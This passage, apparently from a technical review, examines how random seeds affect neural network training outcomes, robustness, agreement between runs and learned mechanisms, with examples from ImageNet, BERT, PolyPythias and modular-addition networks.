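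With 50,000 test images, independent variation from image to image cannot explain the spread between runs on the pixelated set. If the runs' answers varied independently, the standard deviation of accuracy would be at most √(0.197 × 0.803/50,000), or 0.18 percentage points. The observed spread is 13 times that, so answers to many pixelated images must have changed together from run to run. On the ordinary images, the same calculation gives a maximum of 0.19 points, and the observed spread of 0.1 is well below it.

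A spread can be many times larger than 0.1 points and still be modest in absolute terms, and only some of the corruptions produced such large ratios. The runs also did not divide into robust and fragile ones. D'Amour and Heller use one arbitrary run to illustrate that its performance on one corruption was a poor guide to its performance on the others. A network that handles pixelation well may handle blur badly, so a developer who selects for robustness to pixelation cannot assume robustness to blur.

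D'Amour and Heller report a similar pattern of variation in BiT, a larger model with more pretraining. The researchers fine-tuned it 30 times on ImageNet from a copy pretrained on 300 million images, changing only the fine-tuning seed.

In medical imaging, the researchers retrained two research systems that other groups might build on for clinical use. One detected eye disease from retinal photographs, and they tested it on a camera type missing from its training data. The other recognized skin conditions, and they compared its accuracy across patients' estimated skin types. Both systems' overall performance was stable between seeds, but their performance on the new camera type or on particular skin types varied more. These subgroups are much smaller than the ImageNet test set, so the statistical evidence is weaker.

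In the language experiments, the researchers pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times per task, changing the random seed each time, which gave 100 models per task. One task was to rate how similar two sentences are. A model that associates occupations with gender will rate a sentence about a nurse as more similar to the same sentence about a woman than to the one about a man. The seed affected how strongly the models relied on these associations. Part of this variation came from the pretraining seed, which someone who downloads a single pretrained copy cannot see or change.

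In another experiment, on models that predict sudden kidney injury from hospital records, the random seed affected how much the models relied on physiology versus hospital routine. A blood test's result is evidence about the patient, but its timing may reflect a ward's schedule, which another hospital will not share.

### Small groups and sampling noise

Large differences between runs on a small subgroup could be due to chance. Even if seeds had no systematic effect, a few borderline answers would change from run to run, and in a small group a few answers change the score a lot. If answers change independently, the spread in scores between runs is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples. Scores on a group of 100 images would then vary ten times as much as scores on a test set of 10,000, even if the runs did not treat that group differently.

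D'Amour and colleagues used permutation tests to deal with this. They shuffled the group labels on the images, then measured the spread between runs again. A shuffled "camera" has as many images as the real one, but they are grouped at random. Repeating the shuffle many times shows how much spread a group of that size produces by chance, and the real camera's spread has to exceed that. The medical results differ from this baseline far less clearly than the pixelated-image results differ from their own baseline. They support the general claim but would not establish it alone.

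A more direct answer is to use a larger test set for the same group, as a recent speech recognition experiment did. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, fine-tuned a speech model with six seeds on 460 hours of English recordings and measured the ratio between its error rates on the worst-served and best-served accents. When they expanded the accent test from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings, the margin of error due to the choice of recordings became nine times narrower, but the ratio's standard deviation between seeds barely changed, from 1.273 to 1.219. If the variation between seeds had been sampling noise, it would have shrunk along with the margin of error.

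The same six runs also pass the other checks. Their word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on new recordings from the same source as the training data. On Common Voice, a different collection of recordings, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the run with the lowest error on the first test had the highest on Common Voice. A model with four times as many parameters, trained with three seeds, showed a smaller contrast, with differences of up to 0.06 points on the first test and 2.66 on Common Voice.

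All six runs started from identical trained weights, so the seed could affect them only through data order and dropout. With dropout switched off, 78% of the spread between runs remained on the main measure of fairness between ethnic groups. Training for three passes through the data instead of one increased that spread by a factor of 1.2. This counts against the idea that such runs differ only because training ended too soon, although three passes is still short.

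More varied data did help. Ginjala and colleagues compared the effect of the seed with the effect of a design choice, how strongly the model compresses its audio input. The seed caused the larger spread in 23 of 30 comparisons at 460 hours, but in only 6 at 960 hours, after more varied speech was added. Quantity alone does not explain the improvement, because going from 100 to 460 hours of clean speech had made the spread larger. This fits the theory of underspecification, in which new data shrink F* only if they cover cases on which its members disagree, but the experiment had too few runs to separate the effect of variety from that of volume.

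Seed variation of this size also affects claims that one method beats another. If single runs of a method have a standard deviation of σ, the difference between single runs of two equally good methods has a standard deviation of √2σ and exceeds 2.77σ about 5% of the time. For ResNet-50, that threshold is about 0.3 points on ordinary ImageNet images and 6.6 points on pixelated ones. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) applies the same reasoning to medical imaging. It starts from an earlier estimate that 86% of classification papers in the field had more than a 5% chance of falsely claiming superiority. It then adds the variance between seeds, so a paper would need stronger evidence to support such a claim.

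### Certified robustness and lucky seeds

The widest spread between seeds in this line of work comes from a test with no change of camera, hospital or population. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, studied whether tiny changes to an image can alter the label a network gives it. A verifier, a program that reasons mathematically about the network, can sometimes prove that no change of up to ε in any pixel alters the label. Trying out many changes cannot prove this, because it might miss a harmful one. A network's certified robustness is the share of test images for which the verifier finds a proof.

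Le and Cao trained ten small networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and ten more to detect frost in images of the surface of Mars. Within each group of ten, only the seed differed, and training stopped once test accuracy reached a fixed threshold. They ran the verifier on 100 images per network. To test whether seeds that scored well on some images also scored well on others, they split the images in half and correlated the networks' scores on the two halves.

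| Images | ε | Mean certified (%) | Standard deviation (points) | Correlation between halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6 | 22.3 | 0.989 |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3 | 28.9 | 0.986 |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3 | 20.5 | 0.966 |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3 | 6.0 | 0.834 |
| Mars frost | 0.0006 | 62.1 | 5.9 | 0.311 |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1 | 11.8 | 0.733 |

The accuracy of the MNIST networks had a standard deviation of only 0.057 points, so the spread in certified robustness was as much as 500 times larger. The networks' robustness on one half of the images correlated almost perfectly with their robustness on the other half. For the frost networks the correlation was much weaker, as low as 0.311. Le and Cao conclude that picking the most robust seed after verification is unsound, since its advantage may vanish on new images.

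A less worrying explanation for the low correlation is that there may have been little real difference between the frost networks at that value of ε, and so little advantage to carry over. With 100 images and a mean of 62.1%, independent changes in individual answers could produce a standard deviation of up to 4.9 points, and the observed figure was 5.9. At ε = 0.0009, the spread was twice as wide and the correlation rose to 0.733. On MNIST, chance could account for at most about 5 of the 28.9 points. Testing on more frost images would show whether some seeds have an unreliable advantage or never had much of one.

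Two features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to robustness research in general. The verifier had five minutes per image, so a missing proof can mean that the network is fragile or that the proof is hard to find. Le and Cao also trained their networks with a standard loss, but they compare their spreads with the gains reported in 11 papers on improving certified robustness. The largest of those gains was 9.85 points, and Le and Cao note that none of the papers gives a confidence interval. Training designed for certified robustness might narrow the spread between seeds, which their experiment does not test.

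Even where luck carries over, as on MNIST, choosing a good seed improves one model but not the training procedure, so the next retraining again depends on chance. D'Amour and Heller recommend that developers first write down the stress tests an application requires and then change the training, for instance by adding altered copies of the training examples or by building in knowledge of cause and effect. Adding pixelated images would train every run to handle pixelation, whatever its seed.

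## The view that training runs are mostly alike

The seeds that made Le and Cao's digit classifiers robust on half of the test images also made them robust on the other half. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, found almost no such consistency in ordinary accuracy. Jordan trained a small image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard set of pictures in ten categories, changing only the seed. Average accuracy was 94.42%, and the best runs passed 95%. Jordan then scored every run on two halves of the test set, with 5,000 images in each. The quarter of runs that did best on the first half beat the average on the second by only 0.02 percentage points, and the single best run on the first half did no better than average on the second.

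A developer who keeps retraining until the test score looks good therefore gains almost nothing on new images of the same kind. Results like this support the view that fully trained runs are nearly interchangeable, and that their scores differ mostly because of noise from a limited test set.

### Independent errors

Jordan explains the result with a simple statistical model. Some images are harder than others, so let εᵢ be the share of runs that get image i wrong. Now suppose that each run's errors are independent coin flips with these probabilities, so that knowing about one error does not help to predict another. The variance of accuracy between runs is then just the first part of the formula that Zhou and colleagues applied to BERT, which for n images comes to

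(1/n²) Σᵢ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

The model fits very well. In one pair of images, 36.2% of runs classified the first correctly and 60.7% classified the second correctly. If the two results were independent, 21.97% of runs would get both right, and 21.83% did. Of the nearly 50 million pairs in the test set, only five departed from independence by more than two percentage points. The model also predicts that accuracy on the whole test set will vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.145 percentage points, and the observed value was 0.149.

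The small gap between those two numbers is informative, because independent errors average out as a test set grows, while errors that rise and fall together do not. Jordan calls the spread that would remain on an unlimited supply of images from the same source the distribution-wise variance, and proves that an unbiased estimate of it is

n/(n − 1) × (observed test-set variance − variance under independent errors)

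With 10,000 images, the first factor has almost no effect. The square root of 0.149² − 0.145² is about 0.034, close to Jordan's own estimate of 0.033 points for the distribution-wise standard deviation. Applying the same subtraction to Zhou and colleagues' ten BERT runs gives roughly 0.16 points on MNLI and 1.51 on HANS.

Even runs of exactly equal quality have to differ somewhat on a finite test set, and Jordan works out by how much. Take a task with two classes, and suppose that the runs are calibrated as a group: among images that a share q of runs label positive, a share q really are positive. A randomly chosen run is then wrong on such an image with probability 2q(1 − q). The variance of that error between runs is q(1 − q), exactly half as much. If runs have the same underlying accuracy, the variance of their test scores is therefore about

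error rate / 2n

For an error rate of 5% on 10,000 images, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.16 percentage points. Jordan tested the formula on 511 tasks, each made by dividing the ten CIFAR-10 categories into two classes in a different way, and it accounted for 99.6% of the variation in spread across those tasks.

These results hold for long training, here 64 passes through the data. After only four passes, the observed standard deviation was 0.56 points, compared with the 0.22 expected if errors were independent, so those runs did differ in quality. Doubling the learning rate (which sets the size of each training step) from its best value had a similar effect. The standard deviation of test scores rose only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but the distribution-wise variance grew fivefold. On this view, real differences in quality result from training that is too short or badly tuned.

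Individual answers still varied, as in Summers and Dinneen's experiment. After 128 passes, two runs with different seeds disagreed on 5.19% of the test images.

### Unstable fine-tuning and shifted data

Jordan found two situations in which runs differ in quality. The first is unstable fine-tuning. Jordan fine-tuned BERT-base and the larger BERT-large 1,000 times each on a small dataset of sentence pairs, where the task is to decide whether the two sentences mean the same thing. For BERT-base, scores on the test pairs had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but the distribution-wise standard deviation was only 0.21. For BERT-large, the two figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of the spread in its scores came from real differences in quality between runs.

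It therefore makes sense to fine-tune BERT-large several times and keep the run with the best validation score. This is almost useless for BERT-base, where the top 15% of runs by validation score were only 0.09 points better than average on test data. Jordan describes BERT-large's instability as pathological and cites remedies proposed by Mosbach and colleagues, such as training longer with a smaller learning rate. If those remedies work, this exception is due to poorly chosen settings and does not show that seeds matter in general.

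The second exception is harder to dismiss. Jordan trained 1,000 copies of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on ImageNet and estimated their distribution-wise spread on five sets of images.

| Test images | Distribution-wise standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 0.034 |
| ImageNet-V2 (new photographs meant to match ImageNet) | 0.071 |
| ObjectNet (objects in unusual positions and settings) | 0.179 |
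| ImageNet-R (paintings, cartoons and other renditions) | 0.181 |
| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 0.257 |

The variance on drawings is about 57 times the variance on ordinary ImageNet images. The spread is still modest in absolute terms. Among 50 runs, we would expect at least two to differ by more than one point in their accuracy on drawings, whereas the BERT runs had a 66-point range on swapped subjects and objects. However, averaging over a whole dataset can hide larger differences on particular kinds of image.

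No seed was generally better than the others on shifted data. A run's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch explained 14% of the variation in accuracy on ImageNet-R, which also contains many sketch-like images, but only 0.1% of the variation on ObjectNet.

Jordan writes that the reason for the extra variance is unknown, but sees the results as support for a theory by Cohen-Wang and colleagues. They found that the answers of logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, depend more on the initial weights when test inputs lie outside the range covered in training. The model with two weights behaves the same way at the input (1, −1).

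### Fifty pretraining runs

The average loss of a language model also varies little between seeds. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the losses of 300-million-parameter models had a standard deviation of 0.007 to 0.008, whether the initial weights, the data order or both varied.

Loss also falls in a regular way during training. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) compares the loss curves of models of different sizes after rescaling each curve so that its final loss and total computation both equal one. If the training settings suit each size, the rescaled curves lie closer together than the curves of a single model trained with different seeds. In such experiments, the seed adds a small amount of noise to a predictable loss curve.

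The PolyPythias suite extends the comparison from loss to performance on tasks. It contains models trained from ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Van der Wal and colleagues scored the models on eight multiple-choice tests throughout training. They conclude that language modelling is "largely stable", because accuracy followed much the same path for every seed of a given size. But on four of the tests, all the models did about as well as guessing, so those tests reveal little about differences between seeds.

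On the other four tests, the researchers found two runs among the 50 that were more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. Both were at the largest size, 410 million parameters, and both had sudden spikes in their training loss. Such runs may be rare, but they may also become more common as models get larger, since these were two of only ten runs at that size.

The weights of the two outlier runs behaved abnormally before their scores fell. Van der Wal and colleagues computed summary statistics of the weights at each checkpoint, such as their overall magnitude, and used them to sort checkpoints into five states. Stable runs passed through the states in order, whereas the outliers entered one state too early and later returned to a previous one. The method does not yet work as an early warning, because predicting a run's final performance required at least 120,000 of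 its 143,000 training steps.

The models' internal representations also contained similar information. Simple classifiers given these representations could identify parts of speech, names and other linguistic features about equally well for every seed. This result does not show whether individual attention heads have the same function in each run.

Individual answers were less stable than accuracy. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two models agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. At the end of training, kappa was about 0.5. On a test where models choose each of four options equally often, two models with that kappa would give the same answer to 62.5% of the questions. Kappa had been higher, about 0.7, after 1,000 steps, when the models had learned far less. The researchers suspect that the models all began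 with the same wrong default answers.

### Growing apart and back together

That early peak suggests that runs can grow apart while they improve. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, followed the process in the PolyPythias models by comparing the probabilities that different seeds assign to the next token. Their measure uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

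KL(p, q) = Σₛ p(s) log(p(s)/q(s))

where p(s) and q(s) are the probabilities that two models give to token s in the same context. The divergence is zero when all the probabilities match. If one model gives two possible tokens 90% and 10%, and the other gives them 50% each, it is 0.37 (with natural logarithms). Fehlauer and colleagues average the divergence over contexts and pairs of seeds, then put a minus sign in front and call the result convergence, so a higher value means that the runs are more alike.

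The similarity between runs rises and falls during training. For about the first 16 steps, every model gives nearly equal probability to all tokens, and little changes. Between steps 16 and 256, the runs quickly become more alike as they learn how common each token is, largely ignoring context. They then move apart until about step 2,000 as they begin to use context, although every model's loss keeps falling. After that, the larger models slowly become more alike again, while the smallest models end training about as far apart as they started.

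The models begin to agree again at about the time they form induction heads, which are attention heads that help a model continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that these heads may stabilise training, but the only evidence is that the two events coincide.

Agreement between runs also depends on the type of word. Runs come to agree on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of". They agree less on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and they differ more on rare tokens after training than before it. A high average can therefore hide lasting disagreement about the words that carry most of a sentence's content.

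The study covers five seeds per size and 4,662 tokens of mostly English text. One of the five seeds at 410 million parameters is an outlier that van der Wal and colleagues identified, so the results may understate how similar normal runs of that size become.

### Why well-trained models have to agree

Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, prove that independently trained models must make similar predictions under certain conditions. They consider models that predict numbers, and define the disagreement D between models f₁ and f₂ as the average squared difference between their predictions. The proof compares both with a third model f̄, which nobody has to build, whose prediction is the average of the other two. Writing MSE for mean squared error, simple algebra gives

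D(f₁, f₂) = 2(MSE(f₁) + MSE(f₂) − 2 MSE(f̄))

For example, suppose two models predict 0.8 and 0.4 when the correct answer is 0.5. Their squared errors are 0.09 and 0.01, and the average prediction, 0.6, has a squared error of 0.01. The right-hand side is 2(0.09 + 0.01 − 0.02) = 0.16, which is the square of the gap between the predictions. So if averaging two models' predictions would barely reduce the error, the models must already agree closely.

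The next step is to limit how much averaging can help. Two networks with n hidden units each, placed side by side with their outputs averaged, form one network with 2n hidden units. The average therefore cannot beat the best network of that size. Let R_n be the lowest error that any network with n hidden units can achieve, and suppose that both models come within ε of it. Then

D(f₁, f₂) ≤ 4(R_n − R_2n + ε)

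So two models must agree if each is nearly as good as its size allows and doubling the size would bring little improvement. They do not have to be accurate, because even the best possible model may have a large error on a noisy task. Their weights can be completely different, and they can learn from different samples if the samples come from the same source. Eaton and colleagues extend the result to other strongly convex losses, which curve upwards at least as sharply as some fixed parabola.

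How fast agreement improves with network size n depends on how fast error falls. In practice, error often follows a power law, R_n ≈ R* + cn^(−γ), where R* is the error that no network can remove. The difference R_n − R_2n then shrinks in proportion to n^(−γ). Eaton and colleagues report that γ is typically 0.05 to 0.5 in large networks, so making a network ten times larger would reduce this part of the bound by 11% to 68%. For gradient boosting, which builds a predictor by adding many simple models one at a time, the bound falls in proportion to 1/k after k rounds, if each round finds nearly the best model to add.

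Another guarantee does not assume a power law. If errors lie between 0 and 1, doubling the size can reduce the error by α at most 1/α times, so the curve must be flat enough at some size no larger than 2^(1/α). For α = 0.01, that bound is 2¹⁰⁰ hidden units, far too large to be useful in practice.

The hardest condition to check is that training produces a network close to the best possible one of its size. Nobody can calculate R_n for a large network, and if each trained model is 0.01 above it, the bound on D is at least 0.04.

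Measurements on language models support the predicted trend. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) measures disagreement as the gap between the loss of individual models and the loss of their pooled prediction, much as Eaton and colleagues do in their proof. In families of models that differ only in seed, the gap shrank as a power of model size, with exponents between about 0.08 and 0.20, so models ten times larger would disagree about 17% to 37% less. The part of the avoidable loss that pooling cannot remove fell faster, so disagreement between seeds makes up a growing share of the avoidable loss as models get larger. Disagreement also shrank more slowly on tokens that are hard to predict, which fits the pattern that Fehlauer and colleagues found for rare words.

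### What averages can hide

Most of the evidence that runs are alike comes from familiar data or from averages over many inputs and tasks. Jordan acknowledges that runs with nearly equal accuracy on the main distribution can differ significantly on shifted data. The theorem of Eaton and colleagues is limited in the same way, because D is an average over the distribution that the training data came from. In the model with two weights, D is zero between any two fully trained runs, yet their outputs at (1, −1) can be 1 and −1. The theorem is therefore compatible with D'Amour and colleagues' account of underspecification.

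D can also be small even when two models disagree completely on rare inputs. If two models give opposite answers, 0 and 1, to one input in a thousand and agree on all the others, D is only 0.001. Fewer than one in a thousand MNLI training pairs contradict the lexical overlap heuristic.

Averages over tasks can similarly hide differences. In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens with eight different seeds had very different accuracies on several benchmarks, even when the data order was fixed. Their scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations, and their perplexity, a measure based on average loss, were relatively stable. Some of the benchmark variation may be noise from small test sets, which Jordan's method could separate from real differences.

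Seeds can also change what a researcher concludes about a training method. One experiment in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* added a short first stage of training on artificial strings of brackets. This raised the average score on standard tasks by 1.7 to 1.9 points with each of three seeds. On a test of English grammar, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so a researcher with only one seed could have concluded that the extra stage either improves grammar or worsens it.

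## The view that behaviour and mechanism can vary separately

A third view of divergence between runs is that behaviour and mechanism are separate questions. Two runs may reach the same answers by different computations, and runs that use nearly the same computation may still give different answers.

### Four combinations

Some runs seem alike in both behaviour and mechanism. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compares maps of the internal structure of four small language models trained from different seeds. The models went through nearly the same stages of training, and their maps had very similar large-scale layouts. One region developed differently in two of the four models, and the researchers, who studied only the first model closely, do not know why.

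Models can also do the same task by different means. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", a language model should continue with "Mary". *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) cites earlier findings that the small and medium versions of GPT-2 share one circuit for this task, while Pythia models of all sizes share another. The paper also compares the models' representations, using a score that is near 1 when two models' methods cannot be distinguished from their representations alone. The score averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 across them. The families differ in more than their random seeds, so this shows that the task has at least two solutions, but not that retraining GPT-2 would produce both.

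In the opposite case, networks behave differently even though they largely share the same parts. In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) took one BERT model fine-tuned on MNLI and removed about half of its components in 12 different ways. The 12 reduced networks stayed within three points of the full model on MNLI, but their accuracy ranged from 4.1% to 50.2% on HANS pairs like "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The actor ran". Yet nine attention heads appeared in all 12, and also in smaller networks that did little more than follow the heuristics. Four of the nine attend to words that occur in both sentences.

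Removing these shared heads from the full model sharply reduced its accuracy on the hard pairs instead of eliminating the heuristic. This suggests that the heads responsible for better generalization build on the output of the shared ones. The networks differed in which additional heads they kept. They all came from a single training run, so Bhaskar and colleagues show that a shared core can support different behaviour, but not how often separate runs share one.

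Behaviour and mechanism can also differ together. In the model with two weights, for example, a different pair of weights gives a different answer at (1, −1). Transformers trained on brackets are a less trivial example.

### Many attention patterns for one bracket task

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, trained small transformers to continue strings of nested brackets, such as [()]. A closing bracket has to match the most recent unmatched opening bracket. The textbook method tracks these with a stack, adding each opening bracket to the top and removing it when its match arrives. A transformer that used this method might have an attention head that attends to the bracket at the top of the stack, and earlier researchers had reported such heads.

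A good model does not need one. Wen and colleagues analysed two-layer transformers whose first layer passes on only the type and depth of each bracket. Inserting a matched pair such as does not change which brackets may come next. If each pair left even a small trace in the second layer's attention output, enough pairs would drown out the information about unmatched brackets. A model that predicts perfectly at every length must therefore make the two contributions cancel:

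u(opening bracket) + u(closing bracket) = 0

Here u is what a bracket adds to that output. With suitable choices for the rest of the network, this balance condition is also sufficient for perfect prediction. Very different attention patterns can satisfy it, even uniform attention, which gives every earlier bracket equal weight. Models restricted to uniform attention were more than 99% accurate.

This variation occurs in ordinary training. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer models from 40 random initialisations and measured the squared difference between their attention patterns on the same string. The average was 2.20 for models with information about position and 2.27 for models without it, compared with 2.85 for patterns generated at random. All the models were at least 97% accurate on strings like those in training. An attention pattern found in one run is therefore weak evidence about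 the pattern in another. When the team fixed the first layer to pass on only type and depth, the average fell to 0.24 in one version, so a more constrained architecture can make patterns more similar across runs.

The training strings had fewer than 28 brackets. On strings of 400 to 500 brackets, accuracy was well below perfect, and among models with the restricted first layer, those further from balance tended to do worse. Adding a training penalty for changing a prediction when matched brackets are added to the front of a string reduced the imbalance and improved accuracy on long strings. Here a difference in mechanism does go with a difference in behaviour, but looking at where a head attends would not reveal the difference in mechanism.

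### A small sum by clock and by pizza

The best-known dispute about whether two mechanisms are the same concerns modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add numbers that wrap around at 59 and described two methods. Both methods start by placing the numbers at equal intervals around a circle. With 12 numbers, each step is 30°, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°.

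The clock method adds the angles to get 390°, which is the same as 30°, the position of 1. A network stores each angle as its cosine and sine, so it needs a formula such as cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β. This formula multiplies the two inputs together, which attention makes possible.

The pizza method averages the two points instead. The coordinates of 10 and 3 are (0.5, −0.87) and (0, 1), and their average is (0.25, 0.07), which lies inside the circle at 15°, half the correct angle. The average for 7 + 6, which also equals 1, lies in the opposite direction, at 195°. Doubling either angle gives 30°. The network can do this approximately with absolute values, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Ordinary hidden units can compute absolute values without multiplying the inputs.

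Each method gives every candidate answer c a score, and the highest score wins. If θ is the angle between neighbouring numbers, the scores for a + b are

clock: cos(θ(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(θ(a − b)/2)| × cos(θ(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the pizza score is the distance of the average from the centre. These are the results for three sums on the 12-hour clock:

| Sum | Clock: score of the correct answer | Clock: lead over the next best | Pizza: score of the correct answer | Pizza: lead over the next best |
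|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 + 6 = 1 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.97 | 0.13 |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| 1 + 7 = 8 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, 1 and 7 are on opposite sides of the circle, so their average is at the centre. The average of 2 and 8 is also at the centre, although the correct answers are 8 and 10. A single pizza circle therefore cannot distinguish these sums. Trained networks solve this by using several circles, each with its own frequency, which sets how far apart consecutive numbers are. A sum that is hard on one circle is then easier on another.

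Zhong and colleagues tested this by deleting circles from two networks. One, whose attention weights they had replaced with constants, got every sum right when intact, 91.4% with three circles left, and only 32.8% with one. The other, which had ordinary attention, still got every sum right with three circles left. For each isolated circle in the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores, and the clock formula about 75%.

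### Seed or architecture

Architecture seems to have the larger influence on which method a network learns. Zhong and colleagues trained many transformers with attention varying between constant and ordinary. Networks with stronger attention tended to learn the clock and those with weaker attention the pizza, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. Wider networks needed stronger attention to learn the clock.

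The seed may determine whether a network near the boundary learns the clock or the pizza algorithm. Zhong and colleagues name initialisation as one cause of different algorithms, but in their main experiments the attention strength varied along with the seed, so the results do not isolate the seed's effect. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task arranged the numbers in circles, as both algorithms do. Others used lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for later study. Some networks may also have combined clock and pizza circles.

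Frequencies also vary between runs of the same architecture. Two networks can both use the pizza method but space the numbers differently around their circles, so their weights would have little in common if compared one by one.

### One algorithm or two

Later researchers questioned whether the clock and the pizza are really different. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, examined groups of neurons that share a frequency. Before its nonlinear step, a typical first-layer neuron computes cos(α + φ) + cos(β + φ), where α and β are the angles of the inputs and φ is the neuron's own offset. This equals

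(cos α + cos β) cos φ − (sin α + sin β) sin φ

The two sums in brackets are twice the coordinates of the pizza average. A group of such neurons therefore carries only those two numbers, however many neurons it contains.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found this structure in networks with ordinary attention and in networks with constant attention, including the trained clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues published. In both types, two dimensions captured over 99% of the variation within a group. Across 703 networks of each design, neurons in both usually responded most strongly when the two inputs were nearly equal. The researchers conclude that the clock, as originally described, does not arise naturally in practice.

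The two designs still differed widely on Zhong and colleagues' measure of how similarly the output responds to small changes in each input. The gap was 0.78, compared with 0.21 on a measure of how much the output depends on a − b. Some neurons in the ordinary-attention networks also responded directly to the sum of the inputs. There is strong evidence that the two designs share a first-layer representation, but this does not show that their full computations are identical.

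McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue more broadly that the clock and the pizza are two implementations of one algorithm, just as two programs can carry out the same search with different data structures. They compare the networks' strategy to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which breaks a sum into smaller ones. For 10 + 3 on a 12-hour clock, the remainder after dividing by 3 is 1, and the remainder after dividing by 4 is also 1. The only number from 0 to 11 with both remainders is 1. Networks use an approximate version, in which neurons of each frequency narrow the answer down to a set of candidates, and only the correct answer fits all the sets well. The approximate version also works for a prime modulus such as 59, which has no smaller factors to divide by.

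### Levels of description

Whether two runs share a mechanism therefore depends on how much detail the description includes. Each level also supports different predictions.

| Level of description | Are clock and pizza the same? | What it predicts in new conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | Yes, if both answer every sum correctly | Nothing beyond the inputs already tested |
| Overall strategy | Yes, both combine several frequencies | Errors if too few frequencies remain |
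| Steps within each frequency | No | Pizza fails first on nearly opposite inputs; for the clock, the difference between inputs does not matter |
| Frequencies and weights | No, and two pizza networks can differ as well | Which particular sums are fragile in a given run |

The formula for the pizza score illustrates the last row. In the network that Zhong and colleagues analysed, one circle had frequency 17, which placed consecutive numbers 17/59 of a turn apart, so inputs that differ by 26 or 33 are nearly opposite. On another circle, with frequency 3, inputs that differ by 10 or 49 are nearly opposite. A pizza network with other frequencies would have different weak points, even though it fits the same general description. When circles were isolated, the constant-attention network's accuracy fell to zero at particular differences, while the ordinary-attention network's accuracy did not depend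 on the difference in this way.

Comparing raw weights can be too detailed to be useful. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) describes adapters, small trainable additions to a frozen network, trained from 15 seeds. The weight changes from any two seeds were almost perpendicular (cosine similarity 0.026), but their effects on the predictions were highly correlated (0.934). The random starting weights largely fix the directions in which these adapters can change the network, so the weight changes from different seeds would look unrelated whatever the adapters learned.

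*Position* (2026), which calls for more research on how mechanisms develop during training, argues that a scientific theory should describe mechanisms at a level that stays the same across settings. It cites evidence that high-level mechanisms are consistent while the neurons involved change. But a description that covers every run can be too general to explain why the runs differ. For example, "combines several frequencies" describes both the clock and the pizza, but does not explain why one of them has trouble with opposite inputs.

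Similarity between methods can also be a matter of degree. Sun and Toneva wrote transformers that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of their methods sort the list, and two count its entries. On their similarity score, different sorting methods averaged 0.43 with one another but only 0.01 with the counting methods, so a researcher could reasonably count either six methods or two.

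### Do invisible differences matter?

A pragmatist might reply that a difference in mechanism matters only if it shows in behaviour. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) discuss the similar position that an explanation need not be the only valid one if it lets people predict and control the model. Their experiments give this view some support. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute whether exactly one of its two inputs was on. An exhaustive search found 85 subnetworks that did the task perfectly, and each had about 536 valid interpretations on average. If one small network fits so many descriptions, there may be no single answer to whether two networks share a mechanism.

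Stricter tests might rule out many of these descriptions, though, and behaviour can include how a model responds to being changed. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (Lžičař, 2026) compares a table that stores a separate answer for every sum with a single rule for all sums. The two can give identical predictions with identical confidence, but editing one table entry leaves the others unchanged, while changing the rule affects many sums at once. For addition that wraps around at p, the table's predictions can change in p²(p − 1) independent ways and the rule's in only p − 1. On a 12-hour clock, that is 1,584 ways for the table and 11 for the rule. The difference would matter to anyone planning to edit or retrain the model.

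This count depends on which changes the researcher allows. For p = 5, Lžičař obtained a count of 100 for a trained network when its weights could change freely, and 4 for the same network after keeping only the changes that a shared rule permits. Untrained networks gave the same counts. Researchers can therefore use the method to compare proposed mechanisms, but not to discover which one a network has learned.

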